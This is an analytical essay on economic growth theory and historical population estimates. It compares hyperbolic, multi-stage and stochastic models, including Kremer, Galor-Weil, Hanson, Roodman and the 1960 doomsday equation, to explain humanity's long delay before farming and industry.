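When the population is of moderate size, the economy has two possible stable states, one with no schooling and slow technological progress and one with a lot of schooling and fast progress. It stays in the slow state because it started there. Eventually the population grows so large that technology changes fast enough to make schooling worthwhile even when the previous generation had none, and the slow state no longer exists. Schooling then speeds up technological change, which makes schooling more valuable, and the economy moves to modern growth.

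Rising incomes at first let parents afford more children as well as some schooling. Later, the time that schooling takes outweighs this effect and birth rates fall. England's history roughly fits this sequence. In England and Wales, average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Births per 1,000 English women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. But before most of that schooling took place, output growth in Western Europe had doubled, from 0.3% a year in 1500–1700 to 0.6% in 1700–1820. Education therefore better explains why the take-off continued than why it started.

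Galor and Weil call the slow phase a "pseudo steady state" because income stays constant while population and technology grow slowly. The loop ends this phase without any outside event. They mention that a random shock during the middle period could push an economy into the fast state early, but do not pursue the idea.

They also consider a version in which the value of education depends on how advanced technology is rather than how fast it changes. In that version, the take-off would come eventually even if the population never grew. They prefer their own version because the alternative assumes that new technology has favoured skilled workers throughout history, but in parts of the Industrial Revolution it favoured unskilled workers.

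### A technology that waits until it pays

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, explain the take-off without assuming that population affects invention. In their model, people can produce the same good in two ways. The "Malthus" method, a family farm, needs land, labour and capital. The "Solow" method, a factory, needs only labour and capital. Each method improves at a fixed rate, regardless of population size.

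At first, factories are so unproductive that opening one would lose money. Farming improves slowly, but population growth cancels out each improvement, so wages stay flat. Factory productivity keeps rising while the cost of labour and capital does not, until factories can cover their costs. People then start to leave farming, and because factories do not need land, population growth has less and less effect on wages. In the simulation, farms take three generations of 35 years to shrink to less than 1% of the economy's labour and capital. Land also becomes less important, as it did in the United States, where farmland was worth 88% of a year's output in 1870 and 9% in 1990.

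Hansen and Prescott prove that this take-off is inevitable as long as factory productivity grows at all. An observer would see a sudden break, even though the model's rules had not changed and the progress that caused the break had long been under way in a method nobody used. It is hard to see how people could improve factories for centuries before building any, unless the improvement stands for general knowledge, such as how to work metal. The same could be true of farming, if foragers understood how plants grow long before planting them was worth the effort.

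As it stands, though, the model cannot explain the long delay. The slow phase in the simulation lasts only about 200 years, during which population grows by 0.3% a year, the rate that Hansen and Prescott found for the period before 1800. At that rate, two people would have eight billion descendants after about 7,400 years. Growth must once have been far slower, and a model with fixed rates of progress cannot explain why it sped up. Roodman complains more generally that growth models of this type produce steady growth only because the modeller puts it in.

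Hansen and Prescott leave institutions out of their model but suggest they could affect the date of the take-off. A government or guild that kept factories unproductive could delay it, perhaps forever. Hansen and Prescott offer this as a possible reason the Industrial Revolution began in England rather than China, which may have had more usable knowledge.

### Rewards for inventors

Charles Jones gives institutions a larger part in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001). His simulation begins in 25,000 BCE, and Roodman thinks it goes further than any other model of this kind in matching historical data. Jones keeps the loop between people and ideas. His idea equation is close to Kremer's general one, with φ = 0.5, but it counts inventors instead of the whole population. The number of inventors depends on population size and the share of output that society pays to inventors.

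In the simulation, population and technology grow for thousands of years while living standards hardly change, and then incomes rise rapidly. Jones attributes this to the feedback loop between population and technology and to better institutions for rewarding invention, such as property rights. He found that the rising share of output paid to inventors was the most important factor in the transition to modern growth.

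Rewards for inventors change the speed of the loop but not its form. Suppose λ = 1 and a fixed fraction of people are inventors. Halving that fraction halves the growth rate at every population size, so every stage of history takes twice as long. The scale exponent stays the same, and the take-off still happens. A rising fraction makes it earlier and sharper. Jones takes that rise as given, so the model cannot explain why societies began to pay inventors more.

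Institutions like these are also more relevant to the Industrial Revolution than to the long delay. Patents, for example, appeared thousands of years after farming began.

### Slow, stuck or lucky

The models give different answers to whether the take-off had to happen.

| Model | Does a larger population speed up progress? | What ends the slow phase | Is take-off certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Yes | No particular event | Yes, if B is above zero |
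| Roodman, with loss | Yes | No particular event | Only above the threshold |
| Aiyar and colleagues | Yes, by making more techniques worth using | Nothing | No |
| Galor and Weil | Yes | Schooling starts to pay | Yes |
| Hansen and Prescott | No | Factories start to pay | Yes, unless policy prevents it |
| Jones | Yes | The loop, with higher rewards for inventors | Yes, but institutions affect the date |

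Luck matters most in models with two stable states. Roodman cites a 1990 model by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura, in which an economy can settle at either a low or a high income. It could stay poor indefinitely, even with capable people in it, until a chance event moved it to the high-income state. If the chance of escape were one in 3,000 each century, the average wait would be 300,000 years.

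If escaping the trap depended on luck alone, isolated regions would typically have escaped hundreds of thousands of years apart. Luck is therefore a very poor explanation if people in several regions invented farming independently within a few thousand years of one another. Something must have raised the odds everywhere at about the same time, such as a change in climate or a slow build-up of knowledge common to all the regions.

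The difference between continuous and stage models is partly one of degree. Hansen and Prescott's model has slow, hidden progress leading up to the break, and Galor and Weil's relies on the same feedback loop as Kremer's throughout its slow phase. Until schooling becomes worthwhile in Galor and Weil's model, population growth speeds up as the population gets larger, as it does in Kremer's. Estimates of prehistoric population, however accurate, therefore cannot distinguish Galor and Weil's model from Kremer's.

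A true trap is easier to distinguish, because people stuck in one would lose techniques about as fast as they invented them over the long run, and their numbers would rise and fall without a trend. If the loop was already running, foragers shortly before farming should have been more numerous and better equipped than those 200,000 years earlier.

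## Fitting one curve to world population

If population and ideas have driven each other's growth from the start, a single hyperbola should fit the whole record of human population. Researchers have fitted such curves since 1960. The curves match most of the past two thousand years well, but the period before farming was far longer and left far fewer population figures.

### The doomsday equation

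*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) contrasted people with animals such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. Flies mostly compete with one another, so crowding slows their population growth. People can communicate, and the three engineers supposed that a large population able to cooperate would act like a single player in a game against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

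To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to repeat another source. They fitted a curve with three free constants and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent in this formula is 1/B, so the scale exponent B is about 1.01. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

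The bottom of the fraction reaches zero late in 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. The paper's full title includes the date Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) that the exact date was a joke, chosen because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit had an error of plus or minus five and a half years.

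The engineers also argued that the date was easy to predict. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, from the population evidence of their times.

### What population did instead

The table compares the formula with Kremer's figures up to 1990 and the World Bank's for 2023.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
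|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

World population exceeded the formula's predictions for three decades. Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms finds that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to fail around 1993.

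Growth had fallen behind the formula's rate much earlier. The formula requires a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.5% in 1960 and 1.9% in 1974. The actual rate peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and then declined, dropping below the required rate in the mid-1970s. The population stayed above the formula's figure for almost twenty more years. By the middle of 2023, the formula required growth of 29% a year.

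On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, based on the previous month's figure in DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Many countries were by then worried about having too few births. The 1960 paper had estimated that holding population steady would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. Birth rates have since fallen by roughly that much, according to Shendruk (2026), *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Cohen says that von Foerster failed to allow for people choosing smaller families. The equation does leave this out, but the paper discusses ways to bring about smaller families, such as heavier taxes on parents with more than two children.

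The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast in *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (*Science*, 2026). According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), a news report that draws on Birchenall's article, the hyperbola did better in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional forecasts, which were repeatedly too low. But the link between population size and growth rate was already weakening by the mid-1960s. Adding United Nations figures up to 2023 also weakens the relation that Kremer found in 1993, because the few new observations include the largest populations.

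Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replies that Birchenall takes a tongue-in-cheek paper too literally. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, and recalls that von Foerster wanted to show that projecting a fixed trend is hopeless and to prompt people to act on population growth. The 1960 paper supports this reading, since it ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that works like a thermostat.

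The failed forecast does little to weaken the hyperbolic account of the delay. Kremer's fuller model predicts that growth will slow once people become rich enough to want fewer children, and foragers were never close to that rich. But the curve fitted two thousand years of data and was badly wrong within the next 65 years, and extending it back over the whole delay means applying it to a period about 150 times as long as the data cover.

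### Running the formula backwards

Von Foerster and colleagues extended their curve backward for fun. It gave a population of 200,000 a million years ago and put the first human some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The results are more sensible for the period since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

| Date | Formula (millions) | Kremer's table (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BCE | 0.7 | 1 |
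| 25,000 BCE | 7 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 BCE | 16 | 4 |
| 1 CE | 95 | 170 |

The formula was fitted only to the Common Era, so it is impressive that it comes so close to one million in 300,000 BCE, even if the one million is itself a guess. An exponential curve drawn through Kremer's figures for 1 CE and 1960 does far worse, falling to a single person by about 12,900 BCE. Extending the formula backward therefore gives good evidence that growth was once much slower.

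The dates in between fit less well. Between 300,000 and 10,000 BCE, population grows 24-fold in the formula but fourfold in Kremer's table. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, it grows sixfold in the formula but 42-fold in the table. If the table is right, population grew more slowly during the long delay than a hyperbola would predict, and much faster after farming began.

### Kremer's regressions

Kremer tested the relation between size and growth directly. He divided the time from 1,000,000 BCE to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the population at the start of each with its average growth rate over the period. The straight line that fits best is

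growth rate (% a year) = 0.524 × population (in billions) − 0.002

Each additional billion people goes with about half a percentage point of extra growth. The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates (R² = 0.92). The intercept is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as Kremer's simple model requires.

Using only the data since 200 BCE hardly changes the slope. Three older sets of population estimates give slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. Growth also rose with population within each of Europe, China and India.

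Random errors in population estimates should make hyperbolic growth harder to detect. If historians underestimate the population in some year, they overestimate the growth that follows, so small populations appear to grow faster than they did.

Kremer also estimated the scale exponent, B, instead of fixing it at 1. When he gave longer periods more weight, he got 1.03 with all the data and 1.22 without the periods after 1970. Without the weights, the corresponding estimates are 1.43 and 0.91. He advises treating them with caution because a wide range of exponents fits almost equally well.

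He then checked whether the relation had shifted at particular dates. In the weighted data he found no clear break at 200 BCE and little sign of one at 1970, though unweighted tests suggest a shift at both dates. He found no break at 1800 in the full data, but did find one when he used only the data up to 1960. He thinks it plausible that people became more productive at research around the Industrial Revolution. That would mean the constant g changed, which would be an exception to the claim that only size changed.

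A harder problem is that the regression cannot show that population was the cause. Kremer admits that an exponentially growing variable could, for some growth rates, replace population in the equation. He answers that few economic variables grew exponentially over that period, and that a simple theory already explains why population should matter.

### The fit and the delay

An R² of 0.92 over a million years seems to strongly support the hyperbolic account of the delay. One way to check this is to simulate population growth using the fitted line, with the intercept set to zero and the population at some early date as the starting point.

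Starting from one million people in 300,000 BCE, the equation gives an infinite population after 191,000 years, around 109,000 BCE, which is far too early for the population explosion. Starting from four million people in 10,000 BCE, it gives an infinite population after 48,000 years, around 37,700 CE, which is far too late.

The fit looks good anyway because R² depends on absolute differences in growth rates, and almost all of the large differences are recent. The four periods since 1950 account for nearly two thirds of the total variation. Only three of the 37 periods come before farming, and one of those mostly covers *Homo erectus*. If growth in the 275,000 years after 300,000 BCE had been ten times faster than Kremer's figure, one million people would have become about 175 billion by 25,000 BCE, but his R² would be the same to three decimal places.

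That period, a single data point, is so long that the model predicts an infinite population before it ends. For a population of one million, the line predicts growth of 0.00052% a year, close to the table's average of 0.00044%. But the predicted figure is only the starting rate, and in a hyperbolic model the growth rate keeps rising. Kremer mentions the mismatch between instantaneous and average growth in a footnote, and says that an earlier version of his tests, which allowed for it, gave similar results.

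Even the choice of zero for the intercept matters, because the data do not distinguish between intercepts that imply very different histories. The intercept's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, is about 80 times the growth rate of the first *Homo sapiens* in his table. Taken at face value, the small negative intercept makes any population below 4.3 million shrink, so one million people in 300,000 BCE would have fallen to about 1,900 by 10,000 BCE. The weighted regression instead has a tiny positive intercept, which would make the same population explode by about 152,000 BCE.

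Kremer defends using the early figures by arguing that their absolute errors are tiny, even if they are large in proportion. This is a fair defence when testing whether growth rates rose with population, but it doesn't help explain the delay, because even a tiny growth rate compounds over hundreds of thousands of years.

His average growth rates for long periods are more informative. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, and by 0.073% from 1 CE to 1600. The rate rose fiftyfold when farming began, then only doubled in the next period. Yet the geometric mean of each period's starting and ending populations rose by a factor of 12 or 13 both times.

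The next table gives, for each period, the slope that would take population from the first figure to the last if growth followed a hyperbola with B = 1.

| Stretch | Population (millions) | Slope needed (percentage points per billion people) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000–10,000 BCE | 1 to 4 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 4 to 170 | 2.4 |
| 1–1600 | 170 to 545 | 0.25 |
| 1600–1960 | 545 to 3,019 | 0.42 |

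The foragers' slope is almost the same as the slope for 1 CE to 1600. On these figures, foragers' population growth was not unusually slow for their numbers, which fits the view that nothing was missing. In the period after farming began, however, the slope was about nine times as high, and a single curve cannot fit such a temporary rise.

This result depends heavily on the population estimate for 10,000 BCE, though. Kremer's figure of four million is based on archaeological and anthropological evidence, not a count. If the population was 16 million, as the doomsday formula gives, the slopes for the first two stretches would be 0.32 and 0.57, and all four would lie within a factor of about two.

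### Exponential or hyperbolic after farming?

Later researchers disagree about the millennia just after farming began. In *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, Nielsen (2015) plots the inverse of population, 1/P, against time. He finds that it falls in a straight line from 10,000 to 500 BCE, as it does in hyperbolic growth with B = 1. He concludes that population never stagnated or suddenly took off, even during the Industrial Revolution.

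Nielsen fits three separate hyperbolas to the data, though he calls the growth remarkably stable. In the earliest, the growth rate rises with a slope of 2.2 percentage points per billion people, close to the 2.4 in the table above. That curve would have reached infinity around 103 CE, but growth slowed from 0.25% a year in 500 BCE to 0.07% in 500 CE, although the population was larger. The second hyperbola runs from 500 to 1200 with a slope of 0.34, and the third from 1400 to 1950 with a slope of 0.45. Famines, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death fall in the gap between 1200 and 1400. Nielsen's case against stagnation since 10,000 BCE is reasonable, but the slope drops by a factor of more than six between the first two curves, so the growth was hardly one unbroken process.

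Yakovenko estimates that population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, at 0.036% a year, doubling about every 1,900 years. After that the growth rate began to rise with population, at first gently, with a slope of about 0.09. Around 1700 the slope roughly quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. In his account, population did follow the steep hyperbola that von Foerster found, but only for three centuries.

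Yakovenko also fits the slowdown since 2000, with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. DeGeurin reports 8.3 billion for 2026, which is already above that peak, but this number comes from the United Nations, whose recent figures are slightly higher than those in the World Bank series that Yakovenko uses.

Nielsen and Yakovenko disagree about the early millennia largely because they use different population estimates, and no choice of equation can settle which estimate is right. Both start with about 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE. By 3000 BCE Nielsen's line has reached about 15 million, close to the 14 million in Kremer's table, while Yakovenko's exponential has reached about 44 million. If there were only 15 million people by then, most of the growth before 1 CE came late and the curve bends upwards, whereas if there were 44 million, growth started sooner and stayed steadier.

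If Yakovenko is right, the hyperbolic account has a serious problem at the start of farming. His steady growth rate cannot extend far back into the delay, because it would imply a population of one in about 52,000 BCE. The growth rate must therefore have risen about 80-fold from Kremer's rate for early foragers, then stayed constant for seven thousand years while the population grew about twelvefold. A loop with B = 1 would have raised that rate about twelvefold over the same period.

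## Fitting world output: steady acceleration or a few jumps

Population stopped being a good measure of what people can do once birth rates fell while output kept growing. Some researchers have therefore fitted curves to gross world product, with conflicting results. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) divides human history into three long periods of growth at a constant rate, with a jump in the rate from each period to the next. Roodman describes a single process that speeds up throughout, with random shocks. If Hanson is right, the forager population grew no faster at the end of the delay than at the beginning, so a hyperbola is the wrong curve for that period.

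Output figures add almost nothing new about foragers themselves, because both men derive early output from population estimates.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson models world output since two million BCE as the sum of several quantities, which he calls growth modes, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing mode that starts tiny makes no visible difference for a very long time. Eventually it overtakes the slower one, and the total then grows at the faster rate.

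In the revision of May 2000, a plain sum needs four modes to fit well, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponds to nothing obvious in history. It seems to be there only because industry took over more gradually than a plain sum allows. Hanson therefore prefers a version that combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very slow. He estimates a at 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry in turn improved farming.

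| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest mode from | Doubling time, preferred version | Largest mode from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's plain sum has an average error of 1.8%, and his preferred version has one of 1.7%. The best hyperbola has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson's versions fit better partly because each has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has at most three.

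The preferred version also overestimates recent growth. It implies that world output was growing by about 5.5% a year in 2020, rising toward 11%. In Roodman's series, output grew by about 3.5% a year between 2010 and 2019.

### A delay without acceleration

In Hanson's model, the delay is long because output grew slowly in the hunting mode. It doubled every 224,000 years, so it grew only about 2.5-fold over the 290,000 years before farming.

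That leaves the question of why a faster mode didn't start sooner. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, people may have to stumble on the new mode, and a larger economy gives them more chances. Population size still matters in both cases, but it sets off a jump instead of steadily raising the growth rate. Foragers might then have lacked only a large enough population, even if their growth never accelerated.

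But the fitted equation doesn't contain this mechanism. If it is run backwards, its farming mode shrinks to the output of a single person in about 25,000 BCE, and to a fraction of a person before that. Roodman complained in the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that, taken literally, the model has every later revolution already growing two million years ago, only too small to measure. The model has no rule for how the state of the economy leads to the next mode.

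Whether growth was constant in the hunting mode also depends on which prehistoric figures one uses. Hanson distrusted the old estimates in De Long's output series, which Kremer had also used, and replaced them with 10,000 people in two million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. With about four million in 10,000 BCE, these give doubling times of roughly 221,000 years before 750,000 BCE and 247,000 years after, so the growth rate hardly changes. The older estimates show acceleration, with a doubling time of 233,000 years between one million BCE and 300,000 BCE, then 158,000 years, then 58,000 years just before farming, although the last of these is calculated from figures in two different sources.

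Roodman kept the older estimates because he doubted that Hanson's were better. The figure of 10,000 comes from genetic evidence, which measures the breeding population that left descendants, not everyone alive. The figure of half a million appears to contain an arithmetic error. Its source multiplies an inhabited area by a population density, and the product should be 9.65 million. With that correction, population would have fallen by more than half before farming began, and the growth rate would no longer be constant.

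### The next mode

Hanson used the past jumps to estimate the next one. He got three jumps by adding an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. In his preferred version, each new mode doubles between about 150 and 240 times as fast as the one before. Applying the same ratios to industry's doubling time of 6.3 years gives a next mode in which the world economy doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

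The date of the next jump is much less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as much growth as an earlier mode did, the six estimates range from 1976 to 2120, depending on the earlier mode chosen and the way of counting growth. Two of those dates had already passed when he wrote. He also repeated the fit using only data up to 1900. The plain sum then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold because it put the switch to industry forty years too late.

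Three jumps, one of them in the size of animal brains, are weak evidence for any precise forecast. Still, they show that someone who believes growth comes in jumps has no particular reason to expect steady growth from now on.

### Adding chance to the hyperbola

Roodman wrote his paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. He starts from the hyperbolic equation with a constant rate of loss, d, and adds chance. Over a very short time dt, output Y grows by the proportion

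dY/Y = (s·Y^B − d)·dt + σ·Y^(B/2)·dW

The first part is the trend, including losses. In the second part, dW is a small random step, up or down, and σ sets the typical size of the shocks. Shocks to the growth rate get larger as the economy grows, but more slowly than the trend growth rate does. With B = 0.55, an economy a thousand times larger has a trend growth rate about 45 times as high, before losses, and shocks about 7 times as large.

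Kremer's regression handles chance more crudely, by adding a single error to its prediction for each interval. But a plague early in an interval leaves a smaller population, which then grows more slowly for the rest of the interval. A century of good luck has the opposite effect, and its benefits compound. The possible outcomes therefore spread much further than the regression assumes, especially upwards. The regression is also inconsistent with itself, because applying its rule to two successive five-year intervals doesn't give the same result as applying it to a single ten-year interval.

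Roodman's equation treats every interval, whether one year or 275,000, as a series of the same tiny steps. From one observation, it derives a probability distribution for the next, and Roodman chooses the values of s, B, d and σ that make the actual record most likely. He tested the method on simulated histories in which B was set to 0.55. His estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for a regression like Kremer's. The test was bound to favour his method because his equation generated the histories, but it shows how much less precise the cruder regression can be.

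For population since 10,000 BCE, the method gives a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03. Roodman trusts the method less for population than for output, because population affects its own growth only through the economy.

He acknowledges the model's limits. He tied the size of the shocks to B to make the equation solvable, not because history suggested it. The model also has only one variable, so it cannot represent the Malthusian constraint, which involves both population and income.

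### Two starting dates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the output series. Each starts in either 10,000 BCE or one million BCE and uses either yearly or ten-yearly figures after 1950. In the table, "explosion" means the finite-time singularity.

| Start of data | Figures after 1950 | B | Chance, at the start, that growth never takes off | Median explosion year, seen from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
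| 10,000 BCE | One per decade | 0.55 | 1 in 6 billion | 2047 |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 0.43 | 15% | 2073 |
| 1 million BCE | One per decade | 0.63 | 61% | 2041 |
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | 0.52 | 97.8% | 2060 |

Roodman mildly prefers the fit that gives 2047. In that fit, eventual take-off is practically certain from 10,000 BCE onwards, but its date is uncertain. In his sample of twenty simulated histories, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not done so by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

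With data from one million BCE and yearly figures after 1950, the chance that growth never takes off is 97.8%. Only part of the contrast comes from the earlier start. Roodman suspects that yearly figures lower the estimate of B, because they include short booms and slumps that soon cancel out. With one figure per decade in both cases, moving the start from 10,000 BCE back to one million BCE raises the chance of no take-off from almost zero to 61%. That estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 51 percentage points.

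The change comes from the threshold below which losses outweigh gains. In the fit that gives 97.8%, the threshold is an output of $77 million a year, in 1990 dollars, and Roodman puts output in one million BCE at $50 million. The economy therefore starts out shrinking and can recover only through a run of good luck. In 10,000 BCE output was $1.6 billion, more than twenty times the threshold in his preferred fit.

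### Luck or a missing ingredient

Roodman offers two readings of the 97.8%. One is that the model is roughly right and our ancestors were lucky. People only study economic growth in worlds where it took off, so anyone who looks back at history will find that it did, however unlikely that was. This is an instance of the anthropic principle, which says that observers can only find themselves in conditions that allow observers to exist.

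The other reading is that the model leaves out something important. It has no Malthusian constraint, and it applies the same constants before and after people had language. Roodman thinks that before language, a new way of making handaxes may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants did. If so, s was lower for most of the past million years.

Luck can explain why growth took off at all, but it explains the delay poorly. In the fit that gives 97.8%, half of the histories that ever take off do so within about 160,000 years of the start, and practically none take as long as a million years, according to a calculation from Roodman's published estimates. Even among the lucky histories, then, a take-off as late as ours would be unusual.

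The 97.8% also applies to a world some 700,000 years before *Homo sapiens*. By 300,000 BCE, output in Roodman's series had risen to $400 million, about five times the threshold. Putting that figure into the same formulas cuts the chance that growth never takes off to less than one in a million. The median take-off date becomes about 271,000 BCE, and his preferred fit gives nearly the same date from the same starting output. So when it starts at the beginning of our species, the fitted equation predicts an explosion more than a quarter of a million years too early.

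Roodman concedes in his conclusion that the model struggles to combine a million years of near-stasis with a few millennia of explosive growth. The model's good fit since 10,000 BCE is evidence only about farmers and their descendants. At least one of its constants has to change for it to cover the earlier delay as well, and if language changed s, then something was missing after all.

### The industrial revolution and the slow decades

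Even after 10,000 BCE, growth departs from the smooth trend. Roodman fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He did the same for 1870 and 1913, each time including all the earlier data, and output was again above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row suggest that industrial growth did not follow the earlier trend.

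Since 1960 output has departed from the model's predictions the other way, landing lower and lower in the predicted range. If the model were correct, high and low results would follow each other at random. Roodman tested this formally and found that they don't, since chance alone would produce so strong a pattern about 7 times in 1,000.

The projected explosion date of 2047 moves only to 2043 or 2050 when Roodman raises or lowers the ancient figures across their whole range of uncertainty. But the date depends on treating the slowdown since 1960 as a passing fluctuation. Roodman takes the explosion as a sign that the world economy is unstable, rather than as a prediction for a particular year.

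### The 2020 exchange

Roodman's paper appeared while Ben Garfinkel was finishing his own review of the evidence, and Roodman, Garfinkel and Paul Christiano debated it in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. Garfinkel criticized the early data and argued that the industrial revolution was a one-off transition, in which some barrier fell or some new feedback began.

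He pointed out that a regression over the whole record cannot rule this out. If an invented series has no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards, fitting the hyperbolic equation to it gives a B well above zero, even though growth never depended on size. The informative test uses only data from before industry. When Garfinkel ran it on population since 10,000 BCE, B was not clearly above zero until about 1750. Giving longer intervals more weight did push B above zero, but mainly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

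He later added reasons from history. Most of the key inventions came from Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. Farming societies had limited energy because nearly all of it came from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned, and coal removed that limit. Countries today also grow at very different rates for reasons unrelated to size. For example, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history.

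Christiano was not persuaded by most of this. He agreed that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE were too noisy to show acceleration, but thought that without them people should fall back on their prior beliefs, which should favour continuous acceleration. He argued that a model with three separate growth rates has more parameters to adjust, so it will fit better whether or not it is true, and any particular version of it should be considered less likely at the outset. He also thought that people took the three-part model seriously mainly because they already felt that farming and industry were revolutions, and that this feeling relied on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejected in the population data.

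Christiano's other argument was about noise. He had simulated growth that was continuous but random, and found that two unrelated exponentials spliced together often fit it well. An apparent spurt in archaeological data may therefore not be a real jump. Noise could also explain Britain's lead over China, since shocks in Roodman's model can shift a take-off by about 500 years in either direction.

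Garfinkel answered that simplicity was only one consideration. Forager, farming and industrial societies seemed to him so different that it would be surprising if a single equation with stable constants fit them all. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden break less likely, unless there is a reason why they all changed together. Garfinkel thought they had changed within the same few centuries, and that one could believe this without knowing why.

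Roodman mostly sided with Christiano. His objection that B only has to exceed zero, not equal one, led Garfinkel to restate his standard. Garfinkel said that with accurate data, he would call the record from 5000 BCE to 1700 CE consistent with the hypothesis only if the estimate of B was not clearly below 0.5.

Roodman also asked what it means for one curve to fit better than another. Any curve fits any data if the errors can be anything, so a model needs assumptions about how its errors behave. If a curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps climbing, every later error has the same sign, which shows that the shape is wrong. Roodman acknowledged that his own model also falls short by this standard. He had wanted to know whether the apparent revolutions could pass as noise around a smooth trend, and within his model they could not. He found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in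 episodes, and put significant weight on the possibility that all of the episodes are over.

### What the exchange settles about foragers

The exchange settles little about the time before farming, because none of the three offered new evidence about it. Christiano said that Garfinkel had not examined the claims about growth between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, and he expected the data to be too noisy to use. Garfinkel guessed that human evolution and changes in climate explained most of the rises and falls in the forager population.

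Garfinkel and Christiano came close to agreeing about farming. Garfinkel noted that people who keep moving cannot build up capital as farmers can. Christiano, the main defender of continuous acceleration, saw no convincing story for a sudden break at any later date, but allowed that there could have been one when farming began. He divided food into what people find and what they make. The amount they find fluctuates without much of a trend, while the amount they make can grow steadily from almost nothing, so growth in the total jumps when made food becomes a large share of it. Hanson's model adds growth modes together in the same way, on a larger scale.

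Christiano's appeal to simplicity is also weaker for the delay than for later history. A simple curve is preferable when it fits about as well as a complicated one. Roodman's curve fits well from 10,000 BCE, but it misses by more than a quarter of a million years when it starts with the first *Homo sapiens*.

Even with better population figures, it would be almost impossible to tell a constant forager growth rate from a slowly rising one. Suppose there were one million people in 300,000 BCE and four million in 10,000 BCE. Halfway between those dates, constant growth gives 2 million people, a hyperbola with B = 0.55 gives 1.76 million, and one with B = 1 gives 1.6 million. Existing estimates for that period are much too rough to distinguish between these figures.

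## What is known about human numbers before farming

The estimates are rough because foragers left no population counts. Most of the standard figures, including the oldest ones in Kremer's table, come from multiplying a guessed population density by the area people lived in. Geneticists have instead tried to infer past numbers from the DNA of living people, and archaeologists have used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period.

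### Density times area

Kremer took his figure of one million people in 300,000 BC from the ecologist Edward Deevey, in *Human Population* (1960). Deevey assumed a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre across an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres. Fossils and stone tools give some idea of the area, but the density is a judgement about how well people of that time could live off the land. A growth rate calculated from such figures therefore partly reflects what Deevey already believed about early progress.

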